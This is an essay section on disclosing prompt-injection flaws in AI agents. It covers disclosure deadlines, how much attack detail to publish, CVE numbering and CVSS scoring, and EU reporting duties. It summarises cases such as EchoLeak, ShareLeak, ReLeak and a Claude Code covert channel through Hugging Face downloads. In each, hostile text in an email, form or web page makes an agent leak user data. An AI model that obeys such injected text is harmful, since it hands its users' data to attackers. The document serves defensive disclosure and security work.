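If Ana publishes on day 90, Ben's choice hardly matters. But if Ana is the vendor's own engineer, or an outside researcher who accepted a bounty that required silence, Ben may be the only person who will ever tell users.

Ben's discovery seems a poor reason to give the vendor 60 more days, until day 150. A deadline exists to limit how long a vendor can leave users exposed to a flaw it knows about, and this vendor has known since day 0. Ben's discovery also makes secrecy less valuable, because it proves that somebody else could find the leak. Waiting does have some merit, since Ben's report may contain details that the vendor hasn't seen, and he may not know when Ana's arrived.

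Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects users while engineers are working on the fix. But it leaves the timing entirely to the vendor, and in CERT's early days this let flaws stay open for years. If the vendor can only reduce a weakness through training, not eliminate it, the flaw may never be published.

Counting from Ana's report is the best of the three rules, but Ben could also promise the vendor at least 30 days' notice from his own report. If he reported on day 88, publishing on day 90 would give the vendor only two days to check whether his attack really was the same as Ana's, so he would wait until day 118. If he reported on day 60, he would still publish on day 90.

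The rule works only if the vendor tells Ben when the earlier report arrived. If he waited until day 150 without that date, the vendor would gain time by refusing to answer. He could instead tell the vendor in advance that, without a date, he will wait only 45 days from his own report, until day 105.

The vendor may object that Ben's attack needs a separate fix and that its engineers have had only 30 days to work on it. If so, Ben should allow the full 90 days. But the vendor should then reopen his report and consider it for a bounty, because a report of a flaw that needs its own fix isn't a duplicate.

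Shorter deadlines make the whole problem smaller. If Ana had published after 45 days, Ben could have read her account before he started.

Manifold was in much the same position as Ben, because Anthropic closed Manifold's forged-click report under an earlier one. A 90-day deadline would have ended on 26 July if counted from LayerX's report, or 19 August if counted from Manifold's, and Manifold published before both dates. A 45-day deadline would have ended on 11 June or 5 July, and Manifold published after both. Manifold had little reason to wait longer, because LayerX had made the underlying weakness public in May and Anthropic had closed both of Manifold's reports.

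### Bargury's argument against private reports

Security researcher Michael Bargury argued in April 2025, in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, that private reporting is the wrong response to most successful injections. His argument has five steps, and some are stronger than others:

1. Blocking one prompt achieves little, because researchers will find another that works, often on the same day. This was a fair description of the models of early 2025. The newest ones resist far better, so a replacement may now take much longer to find. But a vendor that blocks only the reported wording still leaves the leak itself open.
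2. If a vendor calls such a change a fix, users become less careful. This is true, and it is a good argument against marking a report as resolved after adding a text filter. A vendor could avoid the problem by describing the change accurately, whether or not the researcher had reported it privately.
3. The danger comes from a design choice, because an attacker who controls an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. This holds for an agent that never asks for approval. In the default mode of Claude for Chrome, though, Manifold's forged click could only load a task and wait for the user to approve it. Some attacks also depend on a plain mistake. Nobody at Anthropic is likely to have weighed the risks and decided that an old CAPTCHA should be able to command its extension.
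4. Organisations need vivid examples to judge the risk, and vendors need public scrutiny to hold back dangerous features. This is Bargury's best point. Comment and Control affected three large vendors, and none had published an advisory when the press reported it. But a vivid example is still vivid after 45 days, and it doesn't have to include the exact text of the attack.
5. Researchers should therefore treat injections like malware, which security companies share publicly instead of reporting each new sample to Microsoft or Apple. The comparison is weaker than it looks. As Bargury notes, what they share is usually a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file. Nobody can rebuild the malware from its hash. A hash of an injected prompt would be equally safe to share but almost useless, because changing one word produces a different hash. To share something useful, the researcher would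 often have to publish the attack itself.

Malware also differs in that attackers usually have it before anyone else does, whereas an injection that a researcher wrote in a test account may not have occurred to any attacker yet.

Bargury accepts that private disclosure helps when a flaw can be fixed, and that vendors sometimes take risks without realising it. He wants reports to concern the agent's architecture and not a particular prompt, which is close to the advice to name a component and the change it needs. His disagreement with ordinary disclosure is therefore narrower than his title suggests. He is right that a new wording for a known weakness doesn't need months of secrecy. But a researcher outside the company often can't tell whether a flaw is a mistake or a deliberate choice until the vendor answers, so it still makes sense to report privately first and set a deadline.

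### How much detail to publish

Publishing doesn't have to mean releasing everything at once. Take the leak through images in the invented email assistant. A researcher could describe it at three levels of detail:

| What the researcher publishes | What users can do | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The class of weakness: "Assistants that load images from any address can leak data" | Ask their own vendors about it | Very little, because this kind of leak is well known |
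| The affected product and component: "This assistant loads images from unapproved addresses when it reads email" | Turn off images or disconnect the mailbox | They know which product to attack and how to get data out, but still have to make the model obey |
| The working attack, with its exact wording | Test a fix and adjust their filters | They can copy the attack the same day |

Naming the affected product without publishing the attack usually gives users most of what they need. A warning about the whole class of flaws is too vague for someone deciding whether to keep a particular assistant connected to the company's mail, and few users would run the attack themselves.

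Project Zero publishes technical details and often demonstration code, and argues in its FAQ that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little for attackers in the short term. Its reasons are that a typical report describes one part of a longer attack, so turning it into a usable attack takes a lot of skilled work, and that a patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. Neither reason applies well to prompt injection, because the working attack may be a paragraph of English that anyone can paste into an email, and some of these flaws will not get a patch. Project Zero also says in the FAQ that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer the ones that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic bugs.

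How much the exact wording helps an attacker depends on the model. If almost any instruction hijacks the agent, withholding one wording protects nobody, as Bargury says. But if the agent resists nearly every attempt and the researcher needed weeks to find a wording that works, that wording is the most valuable part of the attack. The case for withholding the wording gets stronger as models get better at resisting injection.

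If a vendor denies a flaw that the researcher has described only in general terms, the researcher can ask a third party, such as CERT/CC or a journalist with technical skills, to check it privately. The Hacker News, for example, unpacked Claude for Chrome and confirmed Manifold's findings in the code. The researcher can also convince readers with a harmless demonstration that moves a made-up string, while leaving out the text that made the model comply.

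Project Zero also publishes in stages. Since July 2025, it has announced the vendor, product and date of each report within about a week of filing it, without technical details. It considers this safe because all complex software has flaws, so learning that one more exists hardly helps an attacker. That is at least as true of AI agents. The date would also help someone like Ben, who needs to know how long the vendor has had the report. A researcher who has accepted Anthropic's or Microsoft's confidentiality terms would need permission first, because even a brief notice might break those terms.

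### Partial fixes and flaws with no expected fix

A partial fix shouldn't restart the deadline. If it did, a vendor could block one wording of the attack every few weeks and postpone publication indefinitely. The researcher should test the change, tell the vendor which attacks still work and keep the original date. A short extension is reasonable if the vendor has a real fix nearly ready. Anthropic's 14-day extension is a good model because it depends on progress towards a fix.

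However, the vendor may not know about a way to bypass the fix, especially if the researcher finds it just before the deadline. It is fairer to publish everything else on time and give the vendor at least two weeks' notice before publishing the details of the bypass. In the meantime, the researcher can say that the fix is incomplete and name the setting that keeps users safe.

A partial fix can also permanently block one part of an attack. Suppose the email assistant no longer loads images from unapproved addresses but still leaks data through link previews. The researcher can publish the image leak in detail and, unless the original report already covered the link previews, treat them as a separate flaw with its own deadline.

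If the vendor says it won't fix a flaw, there is no patch to wait for. Project Zero used to publish these reports immediately, along with its assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasoned that vendors who see no need for a security fix have no grounds for requesting secrecy. This also gave vendors a reason to think carefully before rejecting a report. The new policy doesn't list this exception, so Project Zero presumably now publishes these flaws at the ordinary deadline unless the vendor agrees to an earlier date.

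The older practice still seems right when a vendor has closed a report about an AI agent as informative or accepted the risk, subject to any terms the researcher has agreed to. The researcher should tell the vendor what the published account will contain and allow a week or two for corrections. Some vendors may reconsider when they read the draft.

The hardest case is a vendor that wants to fix the flaw but can only train the model to resist it. Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word was one example, and after 144 days no mitigation covered all of it. More waiting might have lowered the success rate further, but nobody could have said when the work would be complete. The researcher should set a publication date anyway, probably no later than day 90, and publish the affected product, what an attacker could do, and how users can limit the agent's access. The researcher should also give the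 latest success rate, with the date and the model tested, because it may be out of date within weeks. The researcher can keep the exact wording of the attack private for as long as it still works.

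## Informing users: CVE numbers, advisories and legal duties

A company that runs thousands of programs can't follow every researcher's blog, so its security team uses scanners that compare its software with public lists of flaws. Those lists mostly identify flaws by CVE number, so the team can easily miss a flaw without one, even if the researcher has published a full account of it.

### Who assigns a number, and what to do if the vendor declines

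The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign CVE numbers, each within a defined scope. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products, while others are coordinators, research firms or bug bounty platforms. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to assign a number to the organisation whose scope fits best, usually the vendor.

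If the vendor declines, the researcher's options depend on whether the flaw is public:

- The flaw is public. If the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another authority to assign a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.
- The flaw is still private, and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability. The researcher has to use the programme's dispute procedure.
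- The flaw is still private, and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't number it. The researcher can apparently ask an authority of last resort, such as MITRE, to assign a number and publish the record.

The findings in Claude for Chrome and Comment and Control had no CVE numbers when the press covered them, but the 72-hour route was available because they were public.

A rule added in August helps researchers who don't want to accept a bounty programme's secrecy terms. It requires vendors to offer a way to request a CVE number without terms that would prevent anyone from assigning the number or publishing its record. If a vendor accepts requests only through a form with such terms, it loses the first chance to assign the number, and the researcher can go to another authority. The rule doesn't release researchers from terms they have already accepted.

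Every CVE record also needs a link to a public page about the flaw. If the vendor publishes no advisory, the record can presumably link to the researcher's own write-up.

### How the rules count prompt injections

Much like Bugcrowd, the CVE Program counts flaws as separate vulnerabilities if an engineer can fix each one independently. Of the five invented reports on the email assistant, the three that leak data through images would share one CVE number, and the one that makes the assistant send mail would get its own. The link-preview report is harder to classify, because one address check might stop both that leak and the image leak. An authority that can't tell should assign one number, which it can split later.

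Two groups of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot show the difference between one vulnerability and several. In June 2026, TechRadar reported on SearchLeak, in which the security firm Varonis chained a prompt injection to two ordinary web flaws. None of the three did much harm alone, and Microsoft gave the chain one number, CVE-2026-42824. This fits the rule that conditions count as one vulnerability if they cause it only in combination. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways to make Copilot leak data after it reads a hostile email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and Microsoft patched the attacks on three separate dates. These look like three vulnerabilities, although they all start with an email.

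Several other rules affect AI agents:

- Getting past an imperfect filter doesn't normally count as a vulnerability. A new wording that fools an injection detector therefore earns no number by itself, unless the detector has a specific defect or is fundamentally ineffective. The leak behind the filter can still earn one.
- After an incomplete fix, the authority may assign a new number or keep the old one.
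- A well-documented change that a user makes to the default settings should not count. A vendor could cite this rule when an attack works only with approvals switched off. It is a weaker argument if the documentation doesn't mention that outsiders could then command the agent.
- An authority can't refuse a number only because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. It should assign one if the flaw could cause significant harm or if customers need to act or assess their own risk.

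The rule for products built on other products is harder to apply to language models. If the underlying product can be used securely, each vulnerable product built on it gets its own CVE number. If it can't, they all share one. There is usually a safer way to build an agent, because the vendor can stop a misled model from sending data to strangers. This supports separate numbers, though a vendor could argue that one number should cover every agent because outside text can always mislead a language model, so nobody can use one securely. The rules also favour separate numbers when the authority is unsure.

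### CWE-1427 and the four records

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. Its entry CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products that build prompts from outside text in such a way that the model cannot distinguish that text from the developer's instructions.

A CWE entry describes a type of flaw, whereas a CVE number identifies a specific flaw in a product. Engineers therefore can't patch CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, as they would a specific flaw, and companies can't use it to scan for unaffected versions. A report isn't a duplicate just because it falls under the same CWE entry as an earlier one.

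Four numbered flaws in AI agents show how vendors use both systems. The official records confirm all four numbers:

| | EchoLeak | ShareLeak | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-21520 | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Anthropic's coding agent | Google's coding agent and its GitHub Action |
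| Who assigned it | Microsoft | Microsoft | GitHub | Google Cloud |
| Record published | 11 June 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Weakness category | Injection in general (CWE-74) | Command injection (CWE-77) | Over-permissive list, data exposure, covert channel | Improper input validation (CWE-20) |
| Score in the record | 9.3 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| What users had to install | Nothing | Nothing | Version 2.1.163 or later | Version 0.39.1 or later; Action 0.1.22 or later |

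None of the four records uses CWE-1427, so a search for prompt injections by that category would miss them all. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the chosen categories are more useful than CWE-1427 because they point to the code that engineers changed. CWE-1427 would have suited ShareLeak better, since Copilot Studio put a stranger's text directly next to the agent's instructions. Categories can also change. The history in cve-old.yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* lists Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw under command injection until 20 February 2026.

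### What the vendors repaired

EchoLeak let an attacker steal data that Copilot could reach by sending the user an email. The official CVE record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence and names no faulty component. Microsoft told users in its advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it had "fully mitigated" the flaw and that they didn't need to act. Microsoft issued the CVE number for transparency. Outsiders can't tell from either text whether Microsoft blocked a route for data to leave, filtered emails or trained the model.

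The Claude Code record is much more informative. The agent's tool for opening web pages could visit certain sites without asking, including all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), injected text could make the agent request files from an attacker's pages there. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, which gave the attacker a covert way to receive data. The record lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 to 2.1.162, so users could check whether they needed the update.

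The Gemini CLI flaw depended even less on a model. A hostile configuration file in a project could run code on the host computer before the agent's sandbox started, according to the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). This was possible because the agent automatically trusted project folders when it ran without a person present, according to the copy of Google's advisory in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*. Google changed how the agent decides which folders to trust and tightened its rules on tool use, warning that the change could break some automated workflows. Users had to both update and follow Google's guidance on trust.

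Google's CVE record came two months after the advisory, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* (2026) dates to 24 April. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) listed the flaw within three days, but without a CVE number. During those two months, a company whose scanner relied only on CVE records would have received no warning about a flaw that Google rated 10 out of 10.

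### Whether ShareLeak survived its patch

In Capsule Security's test of ShareLeak, text in the comment field of a public SharePoint form made an agent collect customer data and email it to an attacker through Outlook. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026.

Claw Times reported in April that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration" and cited VentureBeat. The VentureBeat article, reposted as *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, does not support this. Its headline suggests a failed patch, but the article describes no test after the patch. In the Capsule testing it describes, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. A separate data loss prevention system didn't react because the agent used an approved Outlook function. Claw Times also called the patch four months old when it was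 three.

The confusion may come from another case in the same article, in which a different company's product did leak data after a patch. Salesforce had repaired a leak in Agentforce by restricting the web addresses that agents could contact. Capsule then found that an agent could still leak data by email, and called this flaw PipeLeak.

There is therefore no published evidence that ShareLeak still worked after 15 January. It is also unconfirmed that the patch stopped every variation, because Microsoft doesn't describe the change in its CVE record. There is some reason for doubt, because the researchers who found an earlier Copilot Studio flaw wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance that, judging from their tests, Microsoft had mainly filtered out their attack text. A researcher could settle the ShareLeak question by running Capsule's original attack on a current agent, then testing whether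 an agent that reads a public form can still email customer data to an outside address.

Claw Times also states that Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, but the VentureBeat article gives that date only for the discovery. If Capsule discovered and reported the flaw on the same day, the repair took 52 days, a week longer than CERT/CC's usual deadline.

Customers had nothing to install to fix ShareLeak, but the VentureBeat article advised that they still search their records from 24 November to 15 January for signs of theft. That period seems too short, because an attacker could have found the flaw before Capsule did. Customers also couldn't tell from Microsoft's one-sentence description in January that SharePoint forms were the problem, and had to wait for Capsule's account in April to find out.

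### How permissions and approvals change a CVSS score

A CVSS score combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formula is:

$$6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The result is rounded up to one decimal place and can't exceed 10. $C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four values describe where the attacker can be, how complex the attack is, which privileges it needs and whether another person has to take part.

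Suppose the email assistant can read the whole mailbox and acts without asking. An attacker only needs to send an email, so the values for ease of attack are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and the second part of the formula comes to 3.89. High harm to confidentiality adds 3.60, which brings the score to 7.5. If the user has to approve the leak, the last value falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 6.5.

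| What the assistant can reach | Acts without asking | Asks the user first |
|---|---|---|
| One folder of minor notes | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| The whole mailbox, read only | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| The whole mailbox, with the power to change anything in it | 9.1 | 8.1 |

In this example, permissions affect the score much more than approvals do. Approval changes the score by one point whether the user reads each request carefully or clicks "yes" out of habit. For a product that offers both modes, whoever assigns the score should state which mode they assumed.

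Scorers can also disagree about the same attack. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The values GCVE lists for the two scores differ only in that Microsoft counted damage beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity, while the US database counted neither.

The official record scores the Claude Code flaw 6.0 under CVSS 4.0, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* gives 9.1 under version 3.1. The difference in version alone can't explain the gap, because a flaw that harms only confidentiality can score at most 8.6 under 3.1. The 9.1 must therefore include some damage to integrity or availability, and the official record lists none. For the Gemini CLI flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) gives 10.0 under version 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3. A company that rushes to patch only "critical" flaws, those scored 9 or above,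 might hurry or wait depending on which score it uses.

The formula doesn't include an attack's success rate. A scorer could rate an unreliable injection as high complexity, which would lower the mailbox example from 7.5 to 5.9, but the only other option is low. The base score also leaves out how many people use the product, how long they were exposed and whether the vendor's change works.

A separate system called EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance, a higher score than about 94% of other vulnerabilities received, even though Microsoft had announced a complete mitigation 17 months earlier. Attackers may still try to exploit the flaw, but the score doesn't help Copilot customers much in deciding what to do.

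### Who is harmed by a silent fix

A silent fix, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without telling anyone, mostly harms people who still run an old version. Many companies pin their software, meaning they keep one tested version until somebody deliberately changes it. Suppose a company pinned Claude Code at 2.1.150 in its build system. Its scanner can use the CVE record to report that this version is vulnerable. Without that record, the company would see only that a newer release exists, as it does nearly every week, and would have no particular reason to install it.

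A vendor's warning also reaches people through other companies. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) each repeat the affected versions or the cause, so customers of either company can learn of the flaw without following Anthropic's announcements. The warning was especially important for Gemini CLI because the update could break automated work, and a team that didn't know about the flaw would have had good reason to delay updating.

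A server-side fix needs no action from users if all of these conditions hold:

- The vendor has changed every copy of the service, and no vulnerable app or extension remains on users' devices.
- Customers don't have to change a setting or a permission.
- Nobody needs to replace passwords or access tokens that an attacker might have taken.
- The vendor has checked its records for earlier attacks, and can tell the affected customers what it found.

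Vendors seldom publish enough for outsiders to check the last condition. Microsoft could truthfully tell users that they had nothing to install to fix EchoLeak, but a bank might still want to know whether anyone had used the flaw against its mailboxes. The CVE Program has a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records that cover only hosted products. Both Microsoft records have it, so a security team can separate flaws it may need to investigate from flaws it has to patch.

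### Why vendors don't want to number every injection

Some customers need to know about a flaw even when they have nothing to install, because they have to decide whether to check their own records or disconnect the agent from sensitive data. The most obvious objection to a CVE number is that it is of little use without an update to install, but this is a better reason to keep the CVE record short and clearly labelled than to publish nothing.

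The CVE counting rules already prevent another outcome that vendors have good reason to fear, a separate record for every wording of an injection. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly, and so many records would make it hard to find the ones people need. The rules assign one number per fix and usually none for a new way past a filter.

A stronger objection is that customers may take a CVE record to mean that a patch has removed the danger, and so become less careful, as Bargury warned. But a vendor can publish a CVE number before it has a fix, and the record can state that a fix is partial. The VentureBeat article recommends treating prompt injection as a risk of the whole class of products and limiting what every agent can do. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell a customer that a particular agent can email data to strangers.

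Companies differ in whether they assign CVE numbers to these flaws and publish advisories. Capsule called Microsoft's decision to assign ShareLeak a CVE number "highly unusual" for a platform on which customers build agents. Salesforce had neither assigned PipeLeak a number nor published an advisory when the VentureBeat article appeared. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default when agents act by email. The new default helps customers who keep it, but those who want to switch it off would need to know about PipeLeak to understand the risk.

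### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets legal duties for companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 apply from 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Article 14 requires companies to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the product's security.

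| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The vendor reports to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These reports are not public, but the vendor must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, everyone who uses the product. If the vendor is too slow, the national team may inform users itself.

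A researcher's private report doesn't trigger the duty if nobody has attacked real users. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A test on the researcher's own accounts is neither malicious nor unauthorised. All three ReLeak patches, for instance, came after the duties began to apply, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that the researchers knew of no real attacks. On that evidence, Microsoft had no duty to report the flaws under the Act. Vendors and researchers may still report such flaws voluntarily.

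Whether the Act covers a hosted agent depends on how the vendor supplies it. The Act covers software products such as coding agents, phone apps and browser extensions. It also covers the vendor's remote processing if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, so the servers behind an assistant's phone app would normally count. An agent that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act, although other EU rules on cloud services may require its operator to report serious incidents.

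A researcher who finds signs of a real attack, such as a hostile instruction on a public page that has already caused an agent to leak someone's data, should put that evidence at the top of the report. The evidence can start the vendor's 24-hour deadline even if the vendor already knows about the flaw. A vendor that closes duplicate reports without reading them risks missing the first evidence of exploitation.

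From December 2027, vendors of covered products must also publish information about fixed vulnerabilities once an update is available. They must identify the affected product and describe the flaw, its severity and the remedy. If they can justify a delay, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. The vendor of an agent that people install themselves would then break the law by fixing a flaw and never disclosing it, even if no attacker ever used the flaw.
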